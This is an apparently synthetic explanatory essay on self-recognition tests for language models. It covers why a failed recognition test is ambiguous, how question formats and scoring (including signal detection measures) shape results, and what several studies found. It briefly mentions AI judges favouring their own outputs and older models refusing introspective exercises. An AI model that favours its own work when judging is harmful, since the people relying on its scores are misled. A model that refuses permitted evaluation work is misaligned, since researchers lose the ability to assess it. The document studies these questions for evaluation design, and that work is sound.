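# Self-recognition framings in language-model studies: when a failed test does not show missing self-knowledge

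## Why a failed recognition test is ambiguous

Self-recognition tests measure whether a language model can tell text it wrote from text that other models or people wrote. Researchers use them to find out how much a model knows about itself, usually by asking it directly. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4 write a short summary of a news article. In a separate session, they gave it the article and that summary, explained that they had a pile of summaries, "some written by you and some written by others", and asked whether it had written this one, yes or no. GPT-4 leaned heavily towards "no", whoever had written the summary.

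A model asked whether it wrote a summary in an earlier session can't answer from memory, because it keeps no record of that session. Writing the summary didn't change its weights (the numbers fixed by training), and the new session contains only what the researcher puts into it. So the model has to judge from the text's length, its phrasing, and how probable each word is under the model's own predictions. A person who finds an unsigned memo and thinks "that sounds like me", without remembering writing it, is in much the same position. Even a literal "no" is defensible, since nothing in the session shows the model writing anything.

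Panickssery and colleagues report that GPT-4 was 73.5% accurate at telling its own summaries from those of two other models and of people, where guessing gives 50%. This counts against concluding that GPT-4 cannot recognise its own summaries. It did better when it had to pick its own from two summaries side by side than when it saw one at a time. Even with one at a time, when asked whether it had written the summary, it gave "yes" somewhat higher confidence for its own text than for anyone else's.

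Published studies disagree on whether models recognise their own text. *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson, Surkov and colleagues, 2024) found no general or consistent ability in ten models, while *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (2024) reports that a small chat model has it. The answer matters because a model that grades other models' work may favour text it recognises as its own. It also matters to anyone who relies on a model's reports about itself, since they need to know whether a "no" reflects missing self-knowledge or the way the question was asked.

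A framing is how a researcher asks a model about itself: the question's wording, its format and its place in the conversation. In a recognition framing, the researcher shows the model a text and asks whether the model wrote it, or shows several and asks which one it wrote. In a self-prediction framing, the researcher asks what the model would write or do in a described situation, such as whether its summary of a given article would open with the place or the person. Self-knowledge is information about this particular model that the model can use, beyond what is true of AI assistants in general. The fact that its summaries run longer than a rival's counts if the model can use it, but the fact that assistants tend to be polite does not. An elicitation failure is a wrong or missing answer that occurs because the question did not get the model to use relevant knowledge it has.

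This is a modest notion of self-knowledge. Panickssery and colleagues likewise use "self" in what they call a prosaic sense, claiming only that the same underlying model wrote the text and is now judging it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets stricter criteria for introspection, including that a model's report on an internal state be accurate, that it depend causally on that state, and that the model could not have inferred it by reading its own earlier output. A model that recognizes its summaries by their length has self-knowledge without introspecting in Lindsey's sense.

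### Competence and performance

Cognitive science describes the gap between having knowledge and showing it as the difference between competence and performance, a distinction Noam Chomsky drew for speakers in 1965. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) explains that in linguistics, competence is an idealised knowledge of a language's grammar, and performance is the constrained form in which that knowledge appears in use. For example, someone who loses track of a long sentence still knows the grammar.

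Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, restate the distinction between performance and competence without relying on a human idea of knowledge. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as the system's computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student can succeed without competence by cheating, or fail despite being well prepared because they panic. They argue that researchers studying language models apply the distinction almost only to discount successes. They use the term "auxiliary oversight" for the neglected error of assuming that a failure always means the capacity is missing.

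Researchers can also look for this difference in language models in a way they cannot in people, because models assign probabilities to strings of words. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) proposes to locate competence in those probabilities and performance in a model's answers to prompts. A study of grammar by Hu and Frank, which Millière and Rathkopf discuss, shows how the two can diverge. The experimenters asked models which is the better sentence, "Every child has studied" or "Every child have studied", and separately compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences. Comparing the probabilities often gave better results, because the question also tested the additional skill of stating a judgment about grammar.

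If a researcher can always blame the test, no result could ever count against competence. Millière and Rathkopf accept an extra demand as an excuse only if it lowers performance and is conceptually independent of the capacity under study. That condition handles the grammar case well enough, but it does not settle every case. For example, language models that solve letter-string analogies in the ordinary alphabet do worse when experimenters shuffle the alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell took the drop as evidence that the models lack a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled version requires counting letter positions, which models do badly without tools. Both sides accept the drop but disagree about whether counting is an extra demand or part of the skill, and testing more shuffled alphabets would not resolve that disagreement.

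Suppose a model can sort its own summaries from everyone else's but never connects either group with the word "you". One could call this an elicitation failure, or one could say that the connection to "you" is the self-knowledge in question, and the model lacks it. Which reading is better probably depends on what the test is for. Requiring the connection seems too strict when the worry is a biased judge, since the ability to sort could be enough to skew the scores. The requirement seems about right when someone wants to rely on the model's statements about itself.

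Animal psychologists have argued over the same inference for decades. In the mirror test, which Gordon Gallup introduced in 1970, a researcher secretly marks an animal where it cannot see and watches whether it uses a mirror to examine the mark. Dogs have not passed this test. In *Smelling themselves* (2017), Horowitz gave 36 dogs canisters of scent instead of a mirror, and they sniffed their own urine for longer when she had added another odour to it. That odour came from diseased tissue and may have been interesting in itself, so she tried anise with 12 more dogs, who sniffed the mixture of anise and urine for longer than anise alone. Gallup objects, in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Study finds dogs recognize themselves based on smell, not sight*, that a change to any familiar smell would draw more attention. He and Anderson also argued that dogs who recognized the smell as their own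 should have gone on to sniff themselves, which Horowitz did not report (quoted in Cazzolla Gatti, *How neglecting original scientific research and claiming for (re)discovering brings us back*).

### The steps from knowledge to answer

For a recognition question to get a correct "yes", several things have to go right in turn. ("Knowing" and "willing" are shorthand here, for information the network can use and for habits that training gave it.)

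1. Understanding the question. The prompt has to make the task clear, and researchers easily underrate how much help people get with this. In one comparison that Millière and Rathkopf describe, people beat language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions, training and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. The GPT-4 prompt gave the article, one summary and no examples, and did not identify the "others".

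2. Having the information. This is the one step where failure means that the self-knowledge is absent. It takes more than telling two authors apart. The Llama 3 experiments in *Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* included the base model, which has only learned to continue text, as well as the chat model that Meta built from it. When the length of the texts varied, the base model did pick up on length as a difference between authors, but it treated the shorter texts as its own when they were in fact likely to be the longer ones. The chat model got the direction right. The paper's suggested explanation is that a model needs earlier exposure to its own text, which the base model had not had.

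3. Applying it to "you". The word could mean the network, the assistant character that the network plays, or the speaker in this one conversation. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) measured the entropy of models' output, roughly how uncertain the model is about the next word, and found it lower when the input was text the model itself had written. In Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct the effect varied with character. Entropy was lowest when the model both wrote and read as its default assistant, and it rose when the model wrote under one persona and read under another. So a signal that could support recognition is partly tied to who "you" happens to be at the moment of asking.

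4. Being willing to say so. GPT-4's bias towards "no" belongs here, and so does the opposite bias that Panickssery and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, which claimed too much. Lindsey found some older Claude models reluctant to take part in introspective exercises at all. Variants that Anthropic had built on the same base models, but trained to avoid refusals, did better. Those exercises concerned internal states and not authorship, so the parallel is loose, but they do show that reluctance can hide an ability. *Know Thyself?* (2025), in which most models rarely answered "yes", concludes that models "either cannot or systematically refuse" to admit that they may have written the text. Those are very different findings, and the low rate of "yes" fits both.

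5. Giving the answer in the required format. The GPT-4 prompt demanded "Yes" or "No" and no other text, which leaves no room to work through the evidence in writing. Millière and Rathkopf collect cases in which a model fails a problem when it must answer at once and solves it when it can write out intermediate steps. Base models have a cruder difficulty. One that cannot reply in the form that a false-belief test requires (a test of what someone with outdated information will think) may still show the competence in the probabilities it gives to the possible completions, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

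A bare "no" looks the same whichever of these went wrong.

### How much a failure should change one's mind

How strongly a failed test counts against self-knowledge depends on how often a model that has the knowledge would fail anyway. In an invented example, there is a 50% chance before the test that the model knows its own text. The test uses many summaries and a pass mark that a model without this knowledge reaches by luck 5% of the time, so such a model fails 95% of the time. A model with the knowledge fails 60% of the time. A failure rate of about 60% would result if each of the four steps other than having the information went right 80% of the time, independently of the rest, because all four would then go right only 41% of the time.

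Bayes' rule, which gives the chance of knowledge once the failure is in, then yields

P(knows | fails) = (0.5 × 0.60) / (0.5 × 0.60 + 0.5 × 0.95) = 0.30 / 0.775 ≈ 39%.

Suppose 100 models have the self-knowledge being tested and 100 lack it, and that 60 of the first group and 95 of the second fail. Of those 155 failures, 60 come from models that have the knowledge, so a failure lowers the probability that a model has it from 50% to 39%, a small change for what could be a large experiment. If models with the knowledge failed only 5% of the time, a failure would lower that probability to 5% (0.025 / 0.5), and it would be reasonable to conclude that the model lacks the knowledge. With the same four steps, a model would have to get each one right nearly 99% of the time to fail that rarely.

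The weaker test also does little to reduce disagreement. A reader who was 90% confident that the model has self-knowledge ends at 85% after the failure, and one who started at 10% ends near 7%. Testing more summaries would not help either if the framing is the problem, because a model that answers "no" to everything would keep doing so, and the larger sample would only make the failure look more certain.

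A pass on the same weak test would be much stronger evidence, raising the estimate from 50% to 89%, because 40 of the knowing models pass and only 5 of the others. This holds only if an unknowing model can pass only by luck. Davidson and colleagues suggest that models given several answers pick the one they rate best, regardless of who wrote it, and a strong model that does this could often pick its own text without recognising it.

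Real failure rates can vary as much as the invented ones. In *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025) describe mirror tests on the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. When researchers put a brown mark on the throat, about the size and colour of a parasite, 37 of 38 fish passed by scraping at it after seeing it in the mirror. When the mark was blue or green, but of the same size and in the same place, none of ten fish passed. Anyone who had tried only blue and green marks would have reported that the species does not recognise itself, and the failed test alone could not have revealed the mistake. Similarly, a language model's "no" does not show how often a model with self-knowledge would fail the test. That rate has to be estimated from other evidence, such as another task in the same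 format that the model ought to pass.

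## Choosing how to ask a model about its own text

How often a model with self-knowledge fails a recognition test depends heavily on the format of the question. The simplest formats are a yes-or-no question about one text and a choice between two texts. Davidson and colleagues had models make up questions, collected several models' answers, and asked each model to pick out its own. In other tests, the model sees labelled examples from two authors and has to say which author it is, or sees a text and has to say who wrote it. These formats require different knowledge, so two experiments on "self-recognition" may measure different things.

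### One summary or two

The experiment with GPT-4's news summaries used the two simplest formats on the same texts, so it gives a fair idea of how much the format matters. Panickssery and colleagues took 1,000 articles from each of two standard news collections with human-written summaries, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small version of Llama 2 summarise the same articles, and matched the models' punctuation and opening capitals to those of the human summaries to remove some easy clues.

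In pairwise presentation, the model is given two summaries of the same article, its own and someone else's, and must identify its own. It can do this without a full picture of its own style, using a single reliable difference from that particular rival, such as which of them writes longer summaries. But a model can fail because it favours the first or the second text. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of the two texts, GPT-4 switched to the other summary 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. These averages also cover a task in which the models picked the better summary, but a rate of 89% means that Llama 2 was mostly choosing by position.

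To correct for order bias, they asked every question in both orders and averaged the probability the model gave to its own summary. Suppose a model gives "first" a probability of 90% when its own summary comes first and 80% when it comes second. It answers "first" both times, but its own summary gets 90% and then 20%, which averages 55%. Because that is above 50%, it shows a slight ability to tell the two summaries apart, which the answers alone would miss.

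Individual presentation is harder. The model sees one summary and answers yes or no, so it has no rival text to compare and needs some idea of how much like its own a text must be before "yes" is right. A general reluctance to claim any text can also sink it, as happened with GPT-4. Panickssery and colleagues got around this by comparing the model's confidence in "yes" for its own summary with its confidence for another author's summary of the same article:

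score = confidence(own) / (confidence(own) + confidence(other))

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 2% for its own summary and 1% for the other, the score is 67%, even though the model answers "no" to both.

When shown pairs of summaries, all three models scored above 50% on average, and GPT-4 reached 73.5%. But Llama 2 could tell its own summaries only from the human ones, and GPT-3.5 had trouble telling its own from GPT-4's. When shown one summary at a time, all three models scored lower, and only GPT-4 could still tell authors apart to any useful degree. Anyone who had tried only the individual format would have concluded that GPT-3.5 could not recognise its summaries at all.

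Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on pairs of summaries from 500 articles with the right choice marked. Both models scored over 90% afterwards, and what they learned on one collection of articles carried over to the other. So the summaries contain enough information to identify the author, and models of this kind can detect it. The result is much weaker evidence that the models knew their own style beforehand. The training taught the models to link a style to the answer "mine", and presumably the same method could have taught GPT-3.5 to claim Llama 2's summaries.

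The better the fine-tuned models recognised their own summaries, the more they favoured them, which is relevant to the worry about biased judges. In a related test, the researchers labelled each summary with an author's name, sometimes the wrong one, and asked the models which summary was better. On the XSUM articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 tended to prefer the summary labelled with their own name, but the effect did not clearly appear on CNN/DailyMail or with Llama 2.

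Changing the kind of text can reverse the ranking of models even when the format stays the same. Panickssery and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues that used pairs of ten-sentence fables. GPT-3.5 did better than GPT-4, which was right less than half the time.

### Questions that models write for one another

A bank may verify a caller by asking for the name of their kindergarten teacher. Because language models share much of their training data, it's unclear what the equivalent question would be for them, so Davidson and colleagues let the models propose the questions. They told each of ten models to write questions whose answers would help it determine whether it or another model had replied. All ten then answered the questions in fresh sessions, and the researchers did not tell them what the questions were for. The researchers then showed each model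 a question with two, three or five answers, one of them its own, and asked it to pick the one it had written.

To pass the test as intended, a model must be able to predict roughly how it and other models would answer an open question. One question required models to invent an entity with three unusual powers. This question has no correct answer, but a model that could draw on its own probabilities would have a good chance of recognizing the entity it was likely to invent.

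Guessing is easier with fewer answers, so the researchers needed a way to compare choices among two, three and five. They assumed that the model gives each answer a score and picks the highest. Scores for other models' answers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The score for its own answer comes from the same distribution shifted up by some amount, which is zero if the model has no ability to recognize its own answer and is guessing. On this assumption, a model that finds its own answer among two 70% of the time should find it about 56% of the time among three and 41% among five. Many models came close to fitting the assumption. With more answers to choose from, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B did better than it predicts, and GPT-4 and Mixtral 8x22B did worse.

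Some models chose their own answer more than half the time in every version of the test, but this may reflect a preference for better answers rather than self-recognition. Claude 3 Opus chose its own answer over GPT-3.5's about 88% of the time, while GPT-3.5 chose its own over Claude 3 Opus's only about 30% of the time. A model that merely lacked self-knowledge would guess and score 50%, so a score of 30% suggests that something drew GPT-3.5 to the other answer. The models' ranking against one another roughly followed public leaderboards of ability, except for GPT-4. When Davidson and colleagues asked instead which answer the model preferred, the results were similar. This is the main evidence for their suggestion that models pick the answer they rate best. If they do, a weak model could fail the test even if it can recognise its own text.

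A few questions produced accuracy above 90% for some models. In those cases, the answer often opened with a stock preamble, refused the request or used unusual formatting. No question produced accuracy above 70% for more than five of the models. Models also did no better on questions they had written themselves. This is perhaps the most telling result, because a model with insight into what is distinctive about its answers should have benefited from choosing the question. But the models may have had some of this insight and been bad at designing questions around it.

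The position of the answers also mattered here, and its effect depended on how many there were. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no position bias with two answers but was strongly biased towards the last with three or five. Longer answers made such biases stronger. Researchers therefore can't assume that a position-bias check with two answers holds for five.

### Why the two studies disagree

Part of the disagreement is about the standard. Panickssery and colleagues credited models with some ability because they averaged above 50%, but Davidson and colleagues looked for success across models and rivals and did not find it. Llama 2 would have failed this stricter standard, since it could not tell its own summaries from GPT-3.5's.

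The two studies also asked models to tell their own text from that of different writers. In the summary experiment, GPT-4 had to distinguish its summaries from those of two weaker models and people, and all three models found the human summaries easiest to tell from their own. Davidson and colleagues included no human answers, and several of their ten models came from the same families. In their statistical comparison, models from the same family generally wrote similar answers, though Claude 3 Opus was an exception. A model with the same self-knowledge would therefore probably have scored lower in their test than in the summary experiment.

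Scoring could account for some of the rest. Davidson and colleagues designed their test to work on closed models, so they used only the model's final answer. Panickssery and colleagues used probabilities. The invented model above, which answers "first" in both orders, scores 55% on probabilities and 50% on its final answers.

I don't think the published results settle how much of GPT-4's 73.5% is due to quality. GPT-4 could be a strong model picking the better text, which is also how Claude 3 Opus's 88% is explained. Llama 2's failures against its stronger rivals fit that explanation. However, GPT-4 found Llama 2's summaries no easier to tell from its own than GPT-3.5's. If it had been choosing the better summary, Llama 2's should have been easier to tell apart, because Llama 2 is the weaker model.

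To rule out quality as a cue, a researcher can use pairs of texts that human raters judge equally good. Matching the pairs by the model's own preferences would be risky, because recognising a text may lead the model to prefer it.

Both experiments used models from early 2024 or before, so they are now mainly useful as lessons in design. Related abilities have changed a great deal since then. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) tested whether 72 models could tell if a person or an AI had written a document's prose. GPT-4o, from 2024, was right 55% of the time, and Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, was right 94% of the time.

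### Sorting authors and finding oneself

A model can fail a pairwise test because it can't tell the two authors apart, or because it can but doesn't identify which one it is. The Situational Awareness Dataset, a 2024 benchmark by Laine and colleagues, has a pair of tasks that separate these possibilities. *AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reuses both tasks in a larger benchmark of 15 cognitive functions. Other parts of the Situational Awareness Dataset test models on facts about themselves, such as their name and parameter count, as *AI Awareness* (2025) describes.

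The model first continues the opening of an existing text, and the experimenters pair its continuation with the one that the human author wrote. In a new prompt they show it both, labelled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2". What happens next depends on the task:

- In the "groups" task, the model sees a new pair of texts by the same two authors and has to match each text to Entity 1 or Entity 2.
- In the "who" task, the model has to say which of the two entities is itself.

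Guessing gives 50% on both the "groups" task and the "who" task. The "groups" task requires no self-knowledge, because the labelled examples supply everything the model needs to know about the authors, and another model could do it just as well. The "who" task gives the model the same examples but no hint about which author it is.

Comparing the two scores helps to locate a failure. If a model does well on "groups" but guesses on "who", it can tell the styles apart but does not connect one of them to "you". If it guesses on both, the failure probably comes earlier. The model may not have understood the prompt, or one labelled pair may be too little to learn two styles from. A model could also do well on "who" and badly on "groups". It might pick Entity 2 as itself because it knows that AI writing tends to be tidy, but lose track when it has to match two further texts.

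AwarenessBench combines the two tasks into one self-recognition score. If the tasks count equally, a model that sorts texts perfectly but guesses about itself gets 75%, the same as a model that scores 75% on both. The benchmark covers 18 models, the newest from August 2025. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above 50 on every function, so it did better than guessing on recognition, but its score doesn't show which task it was good at. AwarenessBench also gives a self-awareness score, which runs from 23.6 for Claude 3 Haiku to 65.9 for Gemini 2.5 Flash without its reasoning mode. This score is even less informative about recognition because it averages recognition with three other functions, one of which is whether the model names the same favourite flower when asked ten times. Anyone who runs these tasks on a current model should report "groups" and "who" separately.

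Another problem with the "who" task is that the other author is always a person. A model can pass if it knows that it is an AI and can recognise AI writing. Neither is self-knowledge in the sense used here, since both are true of AI assistants in general. Passing this way has become much easier. In tests by Desai and colleagues, Gemini 4 Carbon detected 97% of fully AI-written documents and wrongly flagged one human document out of 9,687. Those documents were often longer than the continuations in a recognition test might be, but a current model could probably score highly on "who" without knowing anything about its own style. Replacing the human text with text from another model would fix this.

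Low scores may also reflect general ability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) questions whether the Situational Awareness Dataset measures situational awareness specifically, because its scores correlate moderately with those on MMLU, a broad knowledge exam. Li and colleagues argue that awareness is distinct from general ability, and point to two models that human users rate almost equally but whose overall awareness scores differ by 24 points. Both views could be true of the benchmarks as a whole. For a single failed "who" question, the "groups" score is a more direct check, since it shows whether the model could handle the format.

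### When the model's words are still in the conversation

All of the tests so far remove the model's writing from the original conversation and present it as an anonymous text. If the original exchange is still in the context, the model can look up who wrote what, and the test only measures whether it can read a transcript.

Psychologists use the term "reality monitoring" for distinguishing what one perceived from what one imagined. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard, 2026) adapted a test of it for six open models from the Gemma 3 and Llama families. In some trials the user gave the model two words and the model copied the second. In others the user gave only one word and the model came up with a second. The model then had to say whether the second word came from the user or from itself. The model writes the second word in both cases, so finding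 it in its own reply isn't enough to identify the source. It has to check whether the user supplied the word.

When the question came directly after the word, all six models identified their own words 100% of the time. When the questions came at the end of a block of 10 or 20 word pairs, accuracy on the models' own words fell to 47.6%, against 66.4% on words from the user. Both experiments used the same models and the same simple kind of word. A researcher who ran only one of them might have reported either that these models distinguish their own output from a user's perfectly or that they can't, depending on when the questions were asked.

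Smaller changes of position also affected accuracy, but not in the same way for every model. In one version of the immediate test, the model did everything in a single reply, and in another the steps were spread over four turns. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy on the user's words rose from 94.4% in a single reply to 100% over four turns. Gemma 3 12B often miscopied the user's word, but even when it copied the word correctly, its accuracy fell from 100% to 53.5%.

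Much of the failure after a delay looks like a bias toward crediting the user. Without feedback, the models correctly identified the source of 38.5% of their own words and 76.3% of the user's, an average of 57.4%. One version of Gemma 3 27B got every one of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 runs. When the researchers told the models after each answer whether it was correct, accuracy became almost equal for the two sources, but the average was still 56.6%. Feedback changed which answer the models favoured but did little to improve their overall ability to tell the sources apart. Results varied widely around these averages, and Gemma 3 12B began to swap the two answers when it received feedback.

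The experiment used single words, which carry almost no style, so it gives little evidence about whether a model would recognise a page of its prose. Test designers need to distinguish recognising one's own style from using the conversation to see who wrote what, because the two are easy to confuse. A model that correctly says "yes, I wrote that" about a paragraph earlier in the conversation may only have read the markers that show whose turn it was. If it answers wrongly late in a long conversation, it may still recognise its style in a fresh one. Anyone reporting a recognition result should say whether the model could see the original exchange.

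### Naming the author

In the most open format, researchers give the model a text and ask who wrote it, without listing candidates. Desai and colleagues had 34 models from 11 developers write short stories, news articles and op-eds. They then asked five models to name the developer, model family and exact version behind each text, and to list the evidence before answering. They never asked a model whether it was the author, so a model could name itself correctly without recognizing the text as its own.

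Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, named the right developer for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including texts from two models released after it. It named the right developer for 20% of the texts from the other eight developers, and the exact model for only 5.8% of all texts. It usually named an older model from the same developer instead.

| Model naming the author | Right developer, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google texts | Right developer, other texts | Right exact model, all texts |
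|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

How often the exact model was named correctly depended on how long that model had been public. Opus 5.5 correctly identified the source of about half the texts from the three models released before mid-2025, and none from the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 correctly identified 64% of the texts from the same three older models and one of the 1,792 texts from the newer ones.

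This is probably because models learn from their training data which style goes with which name. Once a model has been public for a while, people have posted a lot of its text online under its name and complained about its habits. Almost none of this exists in anyone's training data for a model released last month. Results for human authors also support this explanation. Opus 5.5 named the writer of 92% of stories by authors it said it knew well, and fewer than 2% of texts by authors it said it did not know at all. Exposure seems the better explanation, though three older models are a small sample and they may also have had more distinctive styles.

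A new model's training data come from before its release, so they contain little or nothing that connects its name with its writing. Its developer may have taught it its name, or may put the name in the instructions at the start of each conversation, but the name alone gives no information about how that model writes. If asked to name the author of its own text, the model might recognise the style as familiar, yet the best answer its training supports might be the name of a predecessor. A wrong version number from a new model is therefore very weak evidence that it lacks self-knowledge. It would be fairer to also score the answer by developer or model family, or to ask the model only whether it wrote the text.

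Correct answers about the developer also need to be interpreted with caution. Gemini 4 Argon did almost as well as Opus 5.5 on texts from the three large developers, so Claude is not the only model that knows how Claude writes. GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash mostly named OpenAI or Anthropic whatever they read, and *Know Thyself?* found a similar preference for GPT and Claude among the models it tested. When a model with that habit attributes an OpenAI text to OpenAI, the correct answer is little evidence that it recognised the writing.

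Style can also point to the wrong developer. Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 and Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts by Moonshot's Kimi K3 to Claude, noting the same dry wit as in Claude's own texts. Anthropic has accused Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and such training would explain the resemblance. If Kimi K3 read its own story and answered "Claude", it might be making a reasonable inference from the style.

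### Matching the format to the claim

Researchers should choose a format based on what they want to claim. Pairwise presentation most closely matches a judge comparing its own answer with another model's. The individual question is closer to asking a model in ordinary use what it wrote. The "groups" and "who" tasks can help explain a failure. Open naming suits questions about what models know of one another's styles, but it is a poor test of a new model's knowledge of itself.

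| Format | What the model must know to pass | Other reasons it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise choice | At least one difference between its own text and this rival's | It favours a position, or picks the better text |
| Individual yes or no | How its text differs from other authors' in general, and how close a match deserves a "yes" | It is reluctant to claim any text, or has no room to reason before answering |
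| Choice among answers to a model-written question | How it would answer, and how other models would | It picks the best answer, favours a position, or faces a question that all models answer alike |
| Labelled pairs, "groups" task | How the two authors in the examples differ (no self-knowledge needed) | One pair of examples is too little, or it loses track of the labels |
| Labelled pairs, "who" task | Which of the two styles is its own, or just which is an AI's if the other author is a person | It can't tell the authors apart, or takes "you" to mean something else |
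| Source of a word earlier in the conversation | Who supplied the word (no knowledge of style needed) | It loses track over a long conversation, or tends to credit the user |
| Open naming | Its own style and the name that goes with it | Its name is too new to appear in its training data, it defaults to a famous developer, or its style resembles another developer's |

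## Telling reluctance from inability when scoring answers

When a model answers "no" to nearly every recognition question, counting its correct answers does not show whether it is unable to recognise its own texts or reluctant to claim them. This distinction matters for interpreting *Know Thyself?* (October 2025), which tested ten models from eight developers, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and reported a consistent failure of self-recognition.

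Each of the ten models wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500, in response to prompts such as "Describe the benefits and challenges of remote work." Each model then judged all 1,000 texts of each length. In one task the researchers asked "Did you generate this text?", and in the other they asked the model to pick the author from a list of the models' names.

Only one text in ten was the model's own, so a model that always answered "no" would get 90% right, which was the study's baseline. Average accuracy was 82.1% on the short texts and 72.3% on the long ones, and no model scored above 90.0%. DeepSeek, Qwen, GPT-5 and Grok almost never answered "yes". GLM-4.5 answered "yes" for nearly half of all the texts, and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so for most of the long ones. The lowest accuracy on the long texts was 11.4%, so that model must have answered "yes" for at least 87% of the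 texts it didn't write.

On the naming task, accuracy was 10.3% for one text length and 10.9% for the other, compared with 10% for guessing. The paper's introduction and results differ on which figure goes with which length. GPT and Claude models had written 40% of the texts but were named in 94.0% of the answers on the short texts and 97.7% on the long ones. Only five models named themselves at least once on the short texts, and only four did on the long ones.

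### Separating the evidence from the threshold

Psychologists use signal detection theory as a standard way to separate ability from reluctance. In memory experiments, people say whether they have seen an item before. *Discovering Structurally Plausible and Interpretable Cognitive Models with Large Language Models* (2026) describes the usual model of this task, in which each item produces a memory signal and the person says "yes" whenever the signal exceeds a threshold. Old items produce stronger signals on average, but some new items produce stronger signals than some old ones. A cautious person sets a high threshold and says "no" to many old items as well as new ones.

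The same model works for authorship if "own" replaces "old". The hit rate H is the share of its own texts that a model claims, and the false-alarm rate F is the share of other authors' texts that it claims. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) gives the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations, so z(50%) is 0 and z(5%) is about −1.64. Discriminability, d′, is the distance between the average signal for the model's own texts and the average for others', and is zero if the model can't tell them apart. The criterion, c, is the threshold's position relative to the midpoint between those averages. A positive value means the model is biased against answering "yes".

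A related measure is the area under the ROC curve, which plots H against F as the threshold moves from strict to lenient. The area is the probability that a random text the model wrote produces a stronger signal than a random text by someone else. Guessing gives 50%. If the signals in both groups are normally distributed with the same variance, the area is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the inverse of z.

Suppose a model says "yes" to 5% of its own texts and 1% of others', and one text in ten is its own. Its accuracy is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 99% = 89.6%, slightly below the 90% it would get by always saying "no". But its d′ is −1.645 + 2.326 ≈ 0.68, which corresponds to an area under the ROC curve of about 69%. The model distinguishes its own texts from others' moderately well, but it rarely says "yes" because its criterion is very strict, at about 2.

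The table compares this model with four others, all invented. F1, which *Know Thyself?* also reports, combines the hit rate with the share of claimed texts that the model wrote.

| Invented model | Claims own / others' texts | Accuracy, one text in ten its own | Accuracy, both groups weighted equally | F1 | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 0% / 0% | 90.0% | 50% | 0% | undefined |
| Reluctant | 5% / 1% | 89.6% | 52% | 9% | 0.68 |
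| Same ability, neutral threshold | 63% / 37% | 63% | 63% | 26% | 0.68 |
| Flips a coin | 50% / 50% | 50% | 50% | 17% | 0 |
| Always "yes" | 100% / 100% | 10.0% | 50% | 18% | undefined |

To beat 90% accuracy, a model must claim its own texts at more than nine times the rate at which it claims others'. With a d′ of 0.68, a model can reach only about 90.003% even at the best possible threshold, where it answers "no" to nearly everything. "No" is therefore the sensible answer for a model that has weak evidence and accounts for how rarely the text will be its own. F1 is not much help either, since the same model could not score above about 27% at any threshold, and *Know Thyself?* treats scores below 30% as a sign of failure.

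In the experiment by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 scored 73.5% on pairs of summaries, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.9. On a test where one text in ten is the model's own, a model with that sensitivity could score at most about 90.05%, barely above the 90% it would get by always denying authorship. Scoring below that baseline is therefore very weak evidence against an ability of the size that earlier work reported.

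*Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) gives a model's own texts and other texts equal weight when scoring answers about single texts. This removes the advantage of always saying "no", but the model's threshold for claiming a text as its own still affects the score. The reluctant model scores 52%, barely above chance, although it separates the texts exactly as well as the neutral model, which scores 63%.

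### Two ways d′ can mislead

Calculating d′ from one hit rate and one false-alarm rate assumes that the signals have the same spread in both groups. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested this assumption on three small models answering factual questions and found that the evidence for correct answers always had a wider spread than the evidence for wrong ones. In the two chat models, the spread was typically 1.6 to 1.9 times as wide. If the spread for a model's own texts were 1.67 times that for others' texts, the reluctant model's 5% hit rate and 1% false-alarm rate would imply an area under the ROC curve of about 42%, slightly worse than guessing. Authorship may not behave like factual questions, but the example shows that a single pair of rates from a very reluctant model isn't enough to determine how well it separates texts overall, which requires scores at several thresholds.

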